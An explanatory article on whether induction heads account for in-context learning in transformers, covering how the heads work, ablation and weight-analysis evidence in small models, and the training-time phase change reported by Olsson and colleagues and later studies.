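# Whether Induction Heads Explain In-Context Learning in Large Language Models

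## In-context learning, induction heads and the claim that connects them

A language model learns in context when it uses earlier text in its prompt to predict better or to do a new task, without any change to its weights. For example, a model given a few English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, will usually produce the French for it, although nobody trained it on that particular exercise. How models do this is a central question in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside neural networks.

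Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed the best-known explanation of in-context learning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They suggested that one small mechanism, the induction head, may account for most in-context learning in models of every size. Their evidence was strong for tiny models and indirect for large ones. They hoped that understanding such mechanisms would help researchers find and anticipate safety problems, which would be much easier if a mechanism found in tiny models also operated in large ones. Whether the proposal holds depends a good deal on how "in-context learning" and "induction head" are defined, since researchers use both terms in more than one sense.

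### Tokens, loss and the parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "cat" is one token, while an unusual name such as "Dursleys" splits into several. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and its unit is the nat. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in twenty gives 3.0 nats. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

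These models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 96. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text, and every layer reads from these vectors and adds its results back in. An ordinary layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

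Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that an attention head does two separable things. It determines which positions to read from, by giving the available positions weights that sum to one. It also determines what to carry over from those positions and how to write it at the destination. Measuring where a head reads therefore doesn't show what it writes, which matters for how researchers identify induction heads. Elhage and colleagues had made much less progress with MLP layers, so they worked mostly on attention-only models, which are small research transformers without MLP layers. They called leaving out these layers a dramatic simplification.

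To test whether a head matters, researchers ablate it, which means they switch it off in a trained model and see what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues used zero ablation, which replaces the head's output with zeros. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, and Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used mean ablation, which replaces the output with the head's average over some collection of texts. Yin and Steinhardt wanted to avoid giving later layers a kind of input they never received in training. With zero ablation, part of the damage may come from such unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the head's function.

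Removing almost any part of a network does some harm, so any ablation needs a control, usually ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because if two heads do similar work, removing one of them may change little.

### Two measures of in-context learning

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made in-context learning widely known. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested the model on a range of language tasks, without updating its weights, under three conditions: with an instruction and no worked examples (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

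A model's few-shot accuracy is the share of new queries it answers correctly after a handful of worked examples. A typical prompt lists input-output pairs, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a query input whose output the model has to supply. For example, the correct continuation of "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used a country-and-capital task like this in their search for function vectors, which represent a demonstrated task inside the model.

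"Cairo" does not appear in that prompt. The examples show what kind of answer to give, but the model has to recall the answer from what it learned in training. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, call such tasks abstractive. In an extractive task, the exact tokens of the answer are in the prompt, as when a passage lists several coloured objects and then asks for the colour of one of them. Merullo and colleagues found that the two kinds of task depend on different parts of the model. Removing a set of middle and later MLP layers did comparatively little harm on extractive tasks, but those layers were crucial for abstractive ones.

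A task can be hard even when the model can copy the answer from the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova gave models word pairs with arbitrary labels, such as "mango monkey: Foo", where "Foo" stood for a fruit followed by an animal. Both labels occur in the prompt, so the task is extractive by the definition above, but the model still has to work out which label fits a pair it has not seen.

Few-shot accuracy measures something people use models for, but it depends on the choice of tasks, and part of it doesn't come from the examples. GPT-3 answered nearly two thirds of TriviaQA questions correctly without any examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or only recognises one from its training.

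The other measure is the loss at each position in a text, which can be recorded without setting any tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that in passages of 1,024 tokens this loss falls steadily, roughly as a power law, as position increases. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more text to go on. LSTMs, an older type of network, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but predicted later ones less well.

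Olsson and colleagues turned this observation into a single number, for which Yin and Steinhardt later proposed the name token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

Both losses are averages over many passages of ordinary text. If a model has an average loss of 2.9 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 nats at the 500th, its token-loss difference is 0.4 nats. The 450 extra tokens of context then raise the probability of the right token by a geometric average factor of about 1.5. A larger difference means that the model gains more from context. Olsson and colleagues called this quantity the "in-context learning score" and defined it as the 500th token's loss minus the 50th's, though they also reported it with the sign used here.

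They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. By the 50th token, the language and type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is close to the end of their 512-token passages. Choosing other positions did not change their conclusions. They preferred this measure to few-shot accuracy because it covers everything a model gains from context and does not require selecting tasks, but they acknowledged that it does not isolate any particular ability.

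They also expected the two measures to go together on average, but the measures respond differently to model size, which is a good reason to keep them separate. Brown and colleagues found that few-shot performance rises strongly with model size, and that on most tasks the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results also widens. Token-loss difference hardly changes. Olsson and colleagues measured about 0.4 nats in almost all their trained models, from two layers up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). A larger model predicts better at both positions by about the same amount, so the improvement cancels in the subtraction. For example, losses of 2.9 and 2.5 nats in a small model and 2.3 and 1.9 nats in a larger one both give a difference of 0.4.

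They found that most of the large models' advantage appears within the first ten tokens, before the stretch that token-loss difference covers. Few-shot prompts can also fall before that stretch, since ten pairs as short as "Greece: Athens" come to roughly 40 tokens and any gain from them comes before the 50th. A mechanism could in principle account for nearly all of one measure, token-loss difference or few-shot accuracy, and little of the other. Yin and Steinhardt found that the two measures respond to the removal of different heads.

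### What an induction head does

Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in two-layer attention-only models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises the probability the model assigns to that token coming next. The usual shorthand is `[A][B] … [A] → [B]`.

In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends mostly to "sat", the token after the first "cat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. After "sat" is added, the same operation raises the probability of "on", and then of each later token in the sentence. A head that handles one token at a time can therefore reproduce a passage of any length. Its prediction can also be wrong, since the second sentence might have continued "The cat slept".

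The head applies the same rule whatever A and B are, including pairs that never occurred in training, rather than storing a table of which words tend to follow which. In its simplest form, it relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token that came just before it. An ordinary single-layer transformer therefore has no induction heads.

In small attention-only models, researchers can confirm all this from the weights. That becomes much harder in large models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour instead. They show the model a sequence of random tokens that repeats, and call a head an induction head if it has two properties:

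- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that induction would predict next, which is the one that followed the current token earlier in the sequence.
- Copying: the head's output raises the probability of the token that it attends to.

The test uses random tokens because in ordinary text a head might attend to a plausible next word for its meaning, without matching repeated tokens. In a random sequence, only repetition makes one token more plausible than another. Heads show the two properties to varying degrees, but Olsson and colleagues found a clear group that showed both far more than chance would produce.

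The prefix-matching score, also called the induction score, puts a number on the attention half of the definition. In Yin and Steinhardt's version, the test sequence consists of 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by a second copy of them, r′₁ to r′₅₀. For an attention head a, the score adds up the attention that falls on the right token at each step of the second copy:

S(a) = Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), for i = 1 to 50

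Here a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the head's attention weight on token rᵢ₊₁ while the model processes r′ᵢ. Yin and Steinhardt then divide by the total attention, so the score lies between 0 and 1, and average over 1,000 random sequences.

Suppose a model is given the shorter sequence "fork blue seven rug fork blue seven rug". An induction head should attend from the second "fork" to the first "blue", from the second "blue" to the first "seven", from the second "seven" to the first "rug", and from the second "rug" to the second "fork", which follows the first "rug". If the head places weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 on these targets, its score is their average, 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over the text would score far lower.

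Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens and Crosbie and Shutova used 50, in both cases repeated four times. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 1,024 heads, Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. There is no agreed cut-off, and researchers usually rank the heads and take the top 1%, 2% or 3%.

A larger difference is that many later studies measure prefix matching but not copying. Crosbie and Shutova did so, and noted that they had identified their "induction heads" by behavior and that only an analysis of the mechanism could confirm them as true induction heads. The practice continues in speech research, where *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses the prefix-matching score as a stand-in for both properties. This is reasonable because heads with high prefix-matching scores tend to copy as well, but there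 are exceptions. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching and negatively on copying. These heads attend to the right token but make it less likely to be predicted. A study that ranks heads by prefix matching alone would count them as induction heads.

### The 2022 hypothesis and its evidence

Literal copying could not explain much of what impresses people about large models. In the prompt about capitals, the last token is the colon after "Egypt". An induction head that matched this colon with the earlier ones would attend to "Athens" and "Beijing" and promote two wrong answers.

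Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis covers more than literal copying. They proposed that large models contain circuits that use the same mechanism as the induction heads of two-layer models, or a similar one, to complete patterns of the form `[A*][B*] … [A] → [B]`, where A* and B* are similar to A and B in the model's internal representation. Translation is their clearest example. If A* and A are the same word in English and French, a head could find A* in the English sentence, attend to the next word, B*, and promote B, the French for B*. They suggested that induction heads in this wider sense "might constitute the mechanism for the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large transformers.

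"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines in-context learning as the fall in loss over the course of a text, measured as the difference in loss between later and earlier tokens. Its hypothesis is mainly about this fall rather than few-shot accuracy, although the paper also looks at a few examples of few-shot tasks. Other researchers extended the hypothesis, and by 2025 Yin and Steinhardt described induction heads as the prevailing explanation of few-shot learning too. Even the fuzzy induction rule, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, doesn't fully explain abstractive tasks, where the answer does not appear in the prompt. If a list of countries and their capitals ends with "Egypt:", the rule could lead a head to attend to the earlier answers and so promote capital cities in general, but some other part of the model would have to supply the link between Egypt and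 Cairo.

Olsson and colleagues called their evidence "preliminary and indirect" and said that they wanted to encourage the reporting of such evidence even when it is not conclusive. It came from 34 transformers, which they followed through training, and from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They made six arguments:

1. Early in training, every model with more than one layer goes through a short phase change, in which induction heads form and token-loss difference jumps.
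2. A change to the architecture that makes induction heads easier to form brings the jump forward, and produces one in single-layer models that otherwise have none.
3. Switching off induction heads in small finished models greatly reduces token-loss difference.
4. Some heads in large models that meet the literal-copying definition also translate or match abstract patterns.
5. In small models researchers can explain from the weights how induction heads work, and the same mechanism could naturally extend to more abstract matching.
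6. Small and large models look alike on most of the measurements, so the simplest explanation is that the same mechanism is at work in both.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" separately grades the evidence that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and the evidence that they contribute the majority of it. For small attention-only models, it rates the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLP layers, it rates the evidence that they contribute some as strong and causal, and the evidence that they contribute the majority as medium and causal. For large models, it rates the evidence for both claims as medium, but the evidence that they contribute some is correlational and mechanistic, while the evidence that they contribute the majority is only correlational.

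The evidence is rated lower for models with MLP layers because ablations are harder to interpret in them. In an attention-only model, the heads' contributions to the final prediction nearly add up, so removing one head shows what it contributed. When MLP layers also process the heads' outputs, removing a head can disturb those layers in ways that have little to do with the head's own role.

The group ran no ablations on large models. The compute needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model, and they ran these tests only on models of up to six layers. Of the six arguments, they graded only the one from timing during training as high as medium for the majority claim in large models. For that claim, they rated the architecture experiment as weak, the examples of versatile heads as showing plausibility, and the continuity between small and large models as an analogy. They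 gave the analysis of weights no grade for that claim because they could not yet carry it out in models with MLP layers. That analysis was most complete in two-layer attention-only models.

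## Evidence from taking small models apart

Two-layer attention-only models are simple enough for researchers to work out from the weights how an induction head operates. Elhage and colleagues did this in 2021 by analysing one-layer models and then asking what a second layer added.

### What a single attention layer can do

An attention head computes three vectors from the vector at each position, called the query, the key and the value. The attention score from position i to position j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one:

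weight(i → j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

The sum runs over all positions up to and including i. The head then averages the values using these weights and writes the result at position i. In Elhage and colleagues' terms, the QK (query-key) circuit sets the weights, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what the head copies and writes.

In a one-layer attention-only model, each attention head can use only the tokens and their positions. Elhage and colleagues showed that such a model consists of statistics about which token follows which, together with "skip-trigrams", patterns of three tokens in which the first can be well before the other two. For example, a head at "in" might attend to an earlier "keep" and raise the probability of "mind". If the same head also raises the probability of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probabilities of "keep … in bay" and "keep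 … at mind", because the head computes where to attend separately from which tokens to promote.

Most of these heads copy tokens. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. This is a crude form of in-context learning, but it relies on token pairs learned in training. The head attends to earlier tokens that often followed the current one in the training data, and it cannot use what followed the current token earlier in the same text.

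### How two heads make an induction circuit

In the text "red fox saw a red", preceded by a special start token, an induction head at the second "red" should raise the probability that "fox" comes next. The circuit does this in three steps.

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token into the current position. The vector at "fox" now contains "red" as well as "fox", in a separate part of the vector.
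2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "red", and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The query matches the key at "fox", because "red" came just before "fox".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token at the position it attends to, which is "fox", and raises its probability.

With some made-up attention scores, the second step looks like this:

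| Token | Token before it | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| red | start | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| fox | red | 4 | 54.6 | 0.89 |
| saw | fox | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| a | saw | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| red | a | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The start token has a slightly higher score than the other non-matching tokens because induction heads usually attend to it when there is no match. Its value vector is small, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

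The model outputs a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and a final softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose that full attention to a token would add 3 to that token's logit. An attention weight of 0.89 on "fox" then adds about 2.7, which multiplies the odds of "fox" by about 14. If the probability of "fox" were 2% without the head, it would be about 23% with it, ignoring the small amounts that the head adds to other tokens. If "fox" does come next, the head reduces the loss on that token from 3.9 nats to 1.5.

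Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the later head builds its keys from the earlier head's output. Heads can also compose through their queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition). In the two-layer model they studied most closely, K-composition with the previous-token head was the most important link, and V-composition made little difference to the loss.

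### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the attention score between two tokens depends only on the tokens themselves and their positions. To attend to "fox" because "red" came before it, a head needs the key at "fox" to contain information about "red", but there is no earlier head to copy that information there. One head therefore can't do induction alone, but this argument leaves open whether many heads in the same layer could do it together.

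In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer that can solve the task. In their version, for each token in a sequence of n tokens, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token, or a special symbol if there was none. A one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of length m and p bits of numerical precision can solve this on every input only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and precision that grows with the logarithm of n.

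The proof uses a known result about communication. Alice has a list of k bits and sends Bob a single message, from which he must work out the bit at one position in the list. Alice does not know which position Bob needs, so her message must contain at least k bits.

Alice and Bob now build a sequence together. Alice puts her bits in the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions with zeros, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and the sequence ends with another question mark. The correct induction output at the end is the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer model, each head's output at that point is a weighted average over all positions, and Alice can calculate her positions' contribution without seeing Bob's tokens. She can send him these partial results in a message whose length is proportional to h × m × p, and he can finish the calculation. Since no message shorter than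 k bits can work, h × m × p must be at least proportional to k, which is about half the length of the sequence. The argument fails for two layers because the vectors at Alice's positions may contain information from Bob's tokens by the second layer.

The theorem concerns growth with length, so it doesn't exclude every one-layer model at a given length. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer, vectors of length 768 and room for 8,192 tokens. Their h × m is 9,216, which exceeds the number of tokens even before multiplying by the precision, so the theorem doesn't rule out induction in a one-layer model of this size. The evidence that such models don't learn induction comes from training. Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models never formed induction heads, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train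 on the task but two-layer ones were not. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a model in which two layers are enough, even with a single head in each.

### Checking the mechanism in the weights

If the explanation of the circuit is right, the weights of an induction head should have two properties: the OV circuit should map each token to itself, and the QK circuit should match each token with itself. The second property applies to the path through the previous-token head. Along that path, the attention score from position i to position j is roughly

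score(i → j) ≈ tᵢᵀ W tⱼ₋₁

where tᵢ is a vector that identifies the token at position i, tⱼ₋₁ identifies the token just before position j, and W is a matrix that combines weights from both heads. For induction, W should give high scores when the two tokens are the same.

These matrices have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, far too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarised the matrices by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the OV matrix is a weighted combination of tokens that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to this combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large majority of positive ones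 suggests copying in the OV matrix and matching in W.

All the induction heads in the two-layer model had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues on both tests. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but this selection did not guarantee the result. They had measured only how strong the composition was, and a strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

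Positive eigenvalues are good evidence that a head copies, but they don't prove it. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −5) and (1, 4) has eigenvalues of about 2.6 and 0.4, yet the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues took the test to show that a head copies on average. They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places.

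Olsson and colleagues later found that the behavioural scores for copying and prefix matching correlate well with the eigenvalue measures in small attention-only models. This is some reason to trust the behavioural scores in larger models, although a different mechanism can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second kind of induction circuit that uses positions. An earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift this position forward by one and attends there. This requires the model to store positional information in the vectors at each position, which GPT-2 does and Anthropic's models did not.

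Masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of always predicting the next one, have a third version of the circuit. The position to be filled contains only a mask, so the query can't come from the token there. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports that earlier heads supply both the query and the key in six such models. A head can therefore pass the behavioural test without containing the circuit from the 2021 analysis.

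### How much the simple circuit explains

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the main findings in its own two-layer attention-only models. In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood described replacing a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and comparing the increase in loss with the increase from removing the head. For example, if removing a head raises the loss by 0.10 nats and idealising its pattern raises it by 0.02, the idealised pattern recovers 80% of the loss increase caused by removal.

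A pattern that always attends to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a pattern that attends only to the first token and to exact `[A][B] … [A]` matches recovered about 65%. Including matches on two tokens, `[A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C]`, recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

Matching on more than one token takes only a small extension of the circuit. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) gave an explicit construction in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. In the first layer, k heads copy the previous k tokens into each position, one token per head. In the second, a single head compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position. If every place counts equally, the head's attention to a position is proportional to exp(β × number of matching tokens), where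 β sets how much more weight closer matches get. With β = 2, a position with two matching tokens gets about 55 times the weight of one with none, and a position with one match gets about 7 times. The head thus combines evidence from full and partial matches, and approaches exact matching as β grows. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which each token depended only on the last few, and these models developed the attention patterns that the construction predicts.

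Redwood later ran a stricter test on another two-layer attention-only model, reported in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Scherlis's test had replaced only the attention patterns, while the later one also checked where the induction heads get their queries, keys and values. It ran every path that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant on input from an unrelated text. If those paths are irrelevant, the loss should hardly change.

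The Redwood researchers tested only points in a text where induction is likely to help. Giving the model's two induction heads only unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the researchers measured how much of this increase each hypothesis avoided. In the simplest version of the circuit, the values and queries come directly from the tokens, and the keys come only from the previous-token head. The claim about values avoided 90% of the increase, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. All three together avoided only 35%.

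They then extended the hypothesis step by step. Allowing for the average effect of all the first-layer heads brought the figure to 62%, and letting the queries and keys draw on the last three tokens brought it to 76%. Including the first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token, along with the previous-token head's actual attention pattern, brought it to 91%. Elhage and colleagues had found a sign of the same complexity in their own model, where a corrected calculation showed that two induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

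The simple circuit is therefore part of how these heads work, but it does not fully describe them even in a two-layer model. The heads can be just as important for in-context learning if their mechanism is complicated. But the term "reverse-engineered" slightly overstates how well they are understood, and larger models are unlikely to be simpler.

### Removing one head at a time

Knowing how a head works does not show how much of a model's in-context learning depends on it. Olsson and colleagues rated their weight analysis as only weak evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models. The strong evidence came from ablation.

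"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined models with one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without. The study saved 200 snapshots of each model during training, removed one attention head at a time from each snapshot, and measured the loss on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens.

Their main method preserved the attention patterns. They ran the intact model and saved every head's attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the other heads forced to use the saved weights. Without the saved weights, removing a previous-token head would also make the induction heads attend to the wrong places. The test therefore measures what each head contributes to the prediction by moving information. It deliberately leaves out what a head contributes by guiding the attention of later heads, so it greatly understates the previous-token head's part in the circuit.

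The method suits attention-only models particularly well because the heads' contributions to the logits are nearly additive. The only other contribution depends on the current token alone, so any in-context learning has to come from the heads. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads accounted for almost all the token-loss difference in these models from the time the heads formed until the end of training.

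Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference, probably because a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or by copying from earlier in the text. Suppose an intact model has losses of 2.9 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. Removing a head that helps with general prediction might raise these to 3.3 and 2.8. The loss rises less at the 500th token because the induction heads have more text to copy from by then and can partly compensate. The difference grows to 0.5, even though the model has become worse at both positions. A larger token-loss difference therefore doesn't always mean a better model.

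There were a few exceptions. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head changed the model's predictions in much the same way as undoing the phase change early in training. Olsson and colleagues could not explain either case.

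For models with MLP layers, the ablations clearly showed that induction heads contribute to the token-loss difference, but Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence only suggestive that the heads contribute most of it. Removing a head can disturb an MLP layer, which makes the head look more important than it is. Removal can also hide a head's importance if an MLP layer uses two heads but works fairly well with either one.

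There is also no obvious rival explanation for in-context learning in two-layer attention-only models. The main alternative is simpler copying heads, but one-layer models have plenty of those and never develop much token-loss difference. Together with the ablations and weight analysis, this makes a convincing case that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, as measured by token-loss difference, in the smallest models.

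None of these experiments measured few-shot accuracy. Attention-only models are a poor guide to it because they lack the MLP layers that Merullo and colleagues found crucial for abstractive tasks, such as recalling that the capital of Egypt is Cairo. A mechanism could therefore explain nearly everything a two-layer model gains from its context and still leave most of what a larger model gains unexplained.

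## Evidence from watching models train

Olsson and colleagues had neither weight analysis nor ablations for their large models, so they relied mainly on evidence from training. They examined successive snapshots of each model to see when induction heads appeared and what else changed at the same time. Their 34 transformers included small models and a series of six with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

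### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues place the phase change in the large models between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, about 1–2% of the way through training. In the small models it came earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

The token-loss difference rose from below 0.15 nats before the phase change to about 0.4 nats after it, and stayed there for the rest of training. This means the extra context multiplied the probability of the correct token by an average of at most 1.16 before the change and about 1.5 after it. The choice of positions does not explain the jump. Before the phase change, loss largely stopped falling after about the 50th token of a passage, but after the change it kept falling beyond that point.

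Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared during the same period. The training loss, which usually falls along a smooth, flattening curve, fell more steeply for a while and left a visible bump. The loss averages over so many predictions that a model could learn arithmetic without visibly changing the curve, so a bump means that predictions changed across a lot of ordinary text. The one-layer model's curve had no bump.

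### Which predictions changed

To find out how the models' behaviour changed, Olsson and colleagues picked one token from each of 10,000 passages and recorded every snapshot's loss on these tokens. The resulting list of 10,000 losses contains much more information about a snapshot's behaviour than an average does. For example, a snapshot with losses of 1 and 5 nats on two tokens has the same average as one with losses of 5 and 1, but the two snapshots make very different predictions.

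Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these lists vary most. The researchers used the top two directions to plot each snapshot as a point and each training run as a path. Every path except the one-layer model's turned sharply during the phase change. Those models had started to improve on different tokens than before, and to get worse on some.

Olsson and colleagues compared the losses on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the phase change, and found that most of the large changes involved repetition. For example, the model splits "The Dursleys" into four tokens, and the last one, "leys", became much easier to predict when the name appeared again. But the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

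An induction head would explain the new error, because it raises the probability of whatever followed "Mrs" earlier and so makes "Potter" harder to predict. A general improvement in prediction would not have this effect.

The researchers pointed out that one paragraph is only an anecdote, but they also ran a more systematic test on the small models. They subtracted the list of losses at the start of the phase change from the list at the end to get the direction of the change. They then removed one head at a time and compared the effect on the losses with this direction. Removing an induction head moved the losses the opposite way, as if partly undoing the phase change. This ties the change in predictions to induction heads in small models, but there is no such test for the large ones.

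### What sets the timing

The phase change came at similar points in models of very different sizes. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that model size has no measurable effect on when induction heads form. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters under various settings, and added six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models with published training snapshots. For each of the 35 models in their analysis, they estimated when the highest prefix-matching score began to rise sharply.

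Two training settings predicted this point well. One is the batch size B, the number of passages that the model processes before each update of its weights. The other is the context size C, the number of tokens in each passage. The fitted formula is

updates before induction heads emerge ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Multiplying the number of updates by the batch size (B) and context size (C) gives the number of training tokens. For a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048, it predicts about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. When each update contains more tokens, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more total tokens.

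Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but the formula may not apply to other training set-ups. The models in Olsson and colleagues' study processed about a million tokens per update, in passages of 8,192 tokens, a length outside the range used to fit the formula. The formula predicts that their induction heads would emerge after about 0.4 billion tokens, which is clearly too early. In the small models, the learning rate also took 1.5 billion tokens to reach its full value, which may have delayed the emergence.

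The training text affects whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues found that models trained on passages of 16 tokens or fewer never developed them, and over 95% of such passages contain no repeated pair of tokens. When the researchers increased the share of passages with repeated pairs and kept the other settings fixed, the heads became stronger but did not clearly form earlier or later.

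They then separated two aspects of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In "the cat sat and the cat ran", two of the seven tokens are repeats, the second "the" and the second "cat". Only "the" is followed by the same token as before, so the frequency is 2/7 and the reliability is 1/2.

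Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of the two and found a fairly clear boundary:

minimum reliability ≈ 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, the reliability has to be about 0.37 if 10% of tokens are repeats, but only about 0.16 if 90% are. Reliability matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were repeats and the reliability was 0.9, but not when 90% were repeats and the reliability was 0.1, although 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense, because copying what came next last time is a bad strategy if it is usually wrong.

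These experiments help explain when and why induction heads form, but not how much a model depends on them. Aoyama and colleagues left open whether the timing affects in-context learning.

### How much the coincidence shows

Induction heads and token-loss difference are very unlikely to have risen together in so many models by chance. But the models were not independent trials. Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, nearly all of them on the same text in the same order, and the models processed similar amounts of text per update, at least early on. Since model size doesn't seem to affect when induction heads form, the agreement in timing between small and large models is weaker evidence than it looks. The main evidence is that the two changes coincide within each run.

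Olsson and colleagues checked some other explanations for the phase change. The gradual increase in the learning rate, which ended partway through the phase change, was the only scheduled change in the small models' training that overlapped with it. Small models trained only on books also went through the phase change, so it does not depend on one dataset.

A common cause is harder to rule out because it would produce the same timing. An induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer, so the phase change might be when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Many other circuits could then form at the same time, and larger models have more heads with which to form them. Olsson and colleagues considered this the most compelling alternative, and suggested that above some model size these other circuits could together contribute more to in-context learning than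 induction heads do.

The timing is also much less precise for the large models. The small models have 200 snapshots each, but the large ones have only 14 or 15, at intervals that double. One snapshot comes at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so at most one falls within the phase change. That is enough to show that both quantities rose between neighbouring snapshots, but not which rose first or whether their curves have the same shape.

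*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial replication in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It found that induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens in most of these models. This is useful because another group trained the models on different data. But the Pythia snapshots around this point are at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, so they add little precision, and the result concerns the heads rather than token-loss difference.

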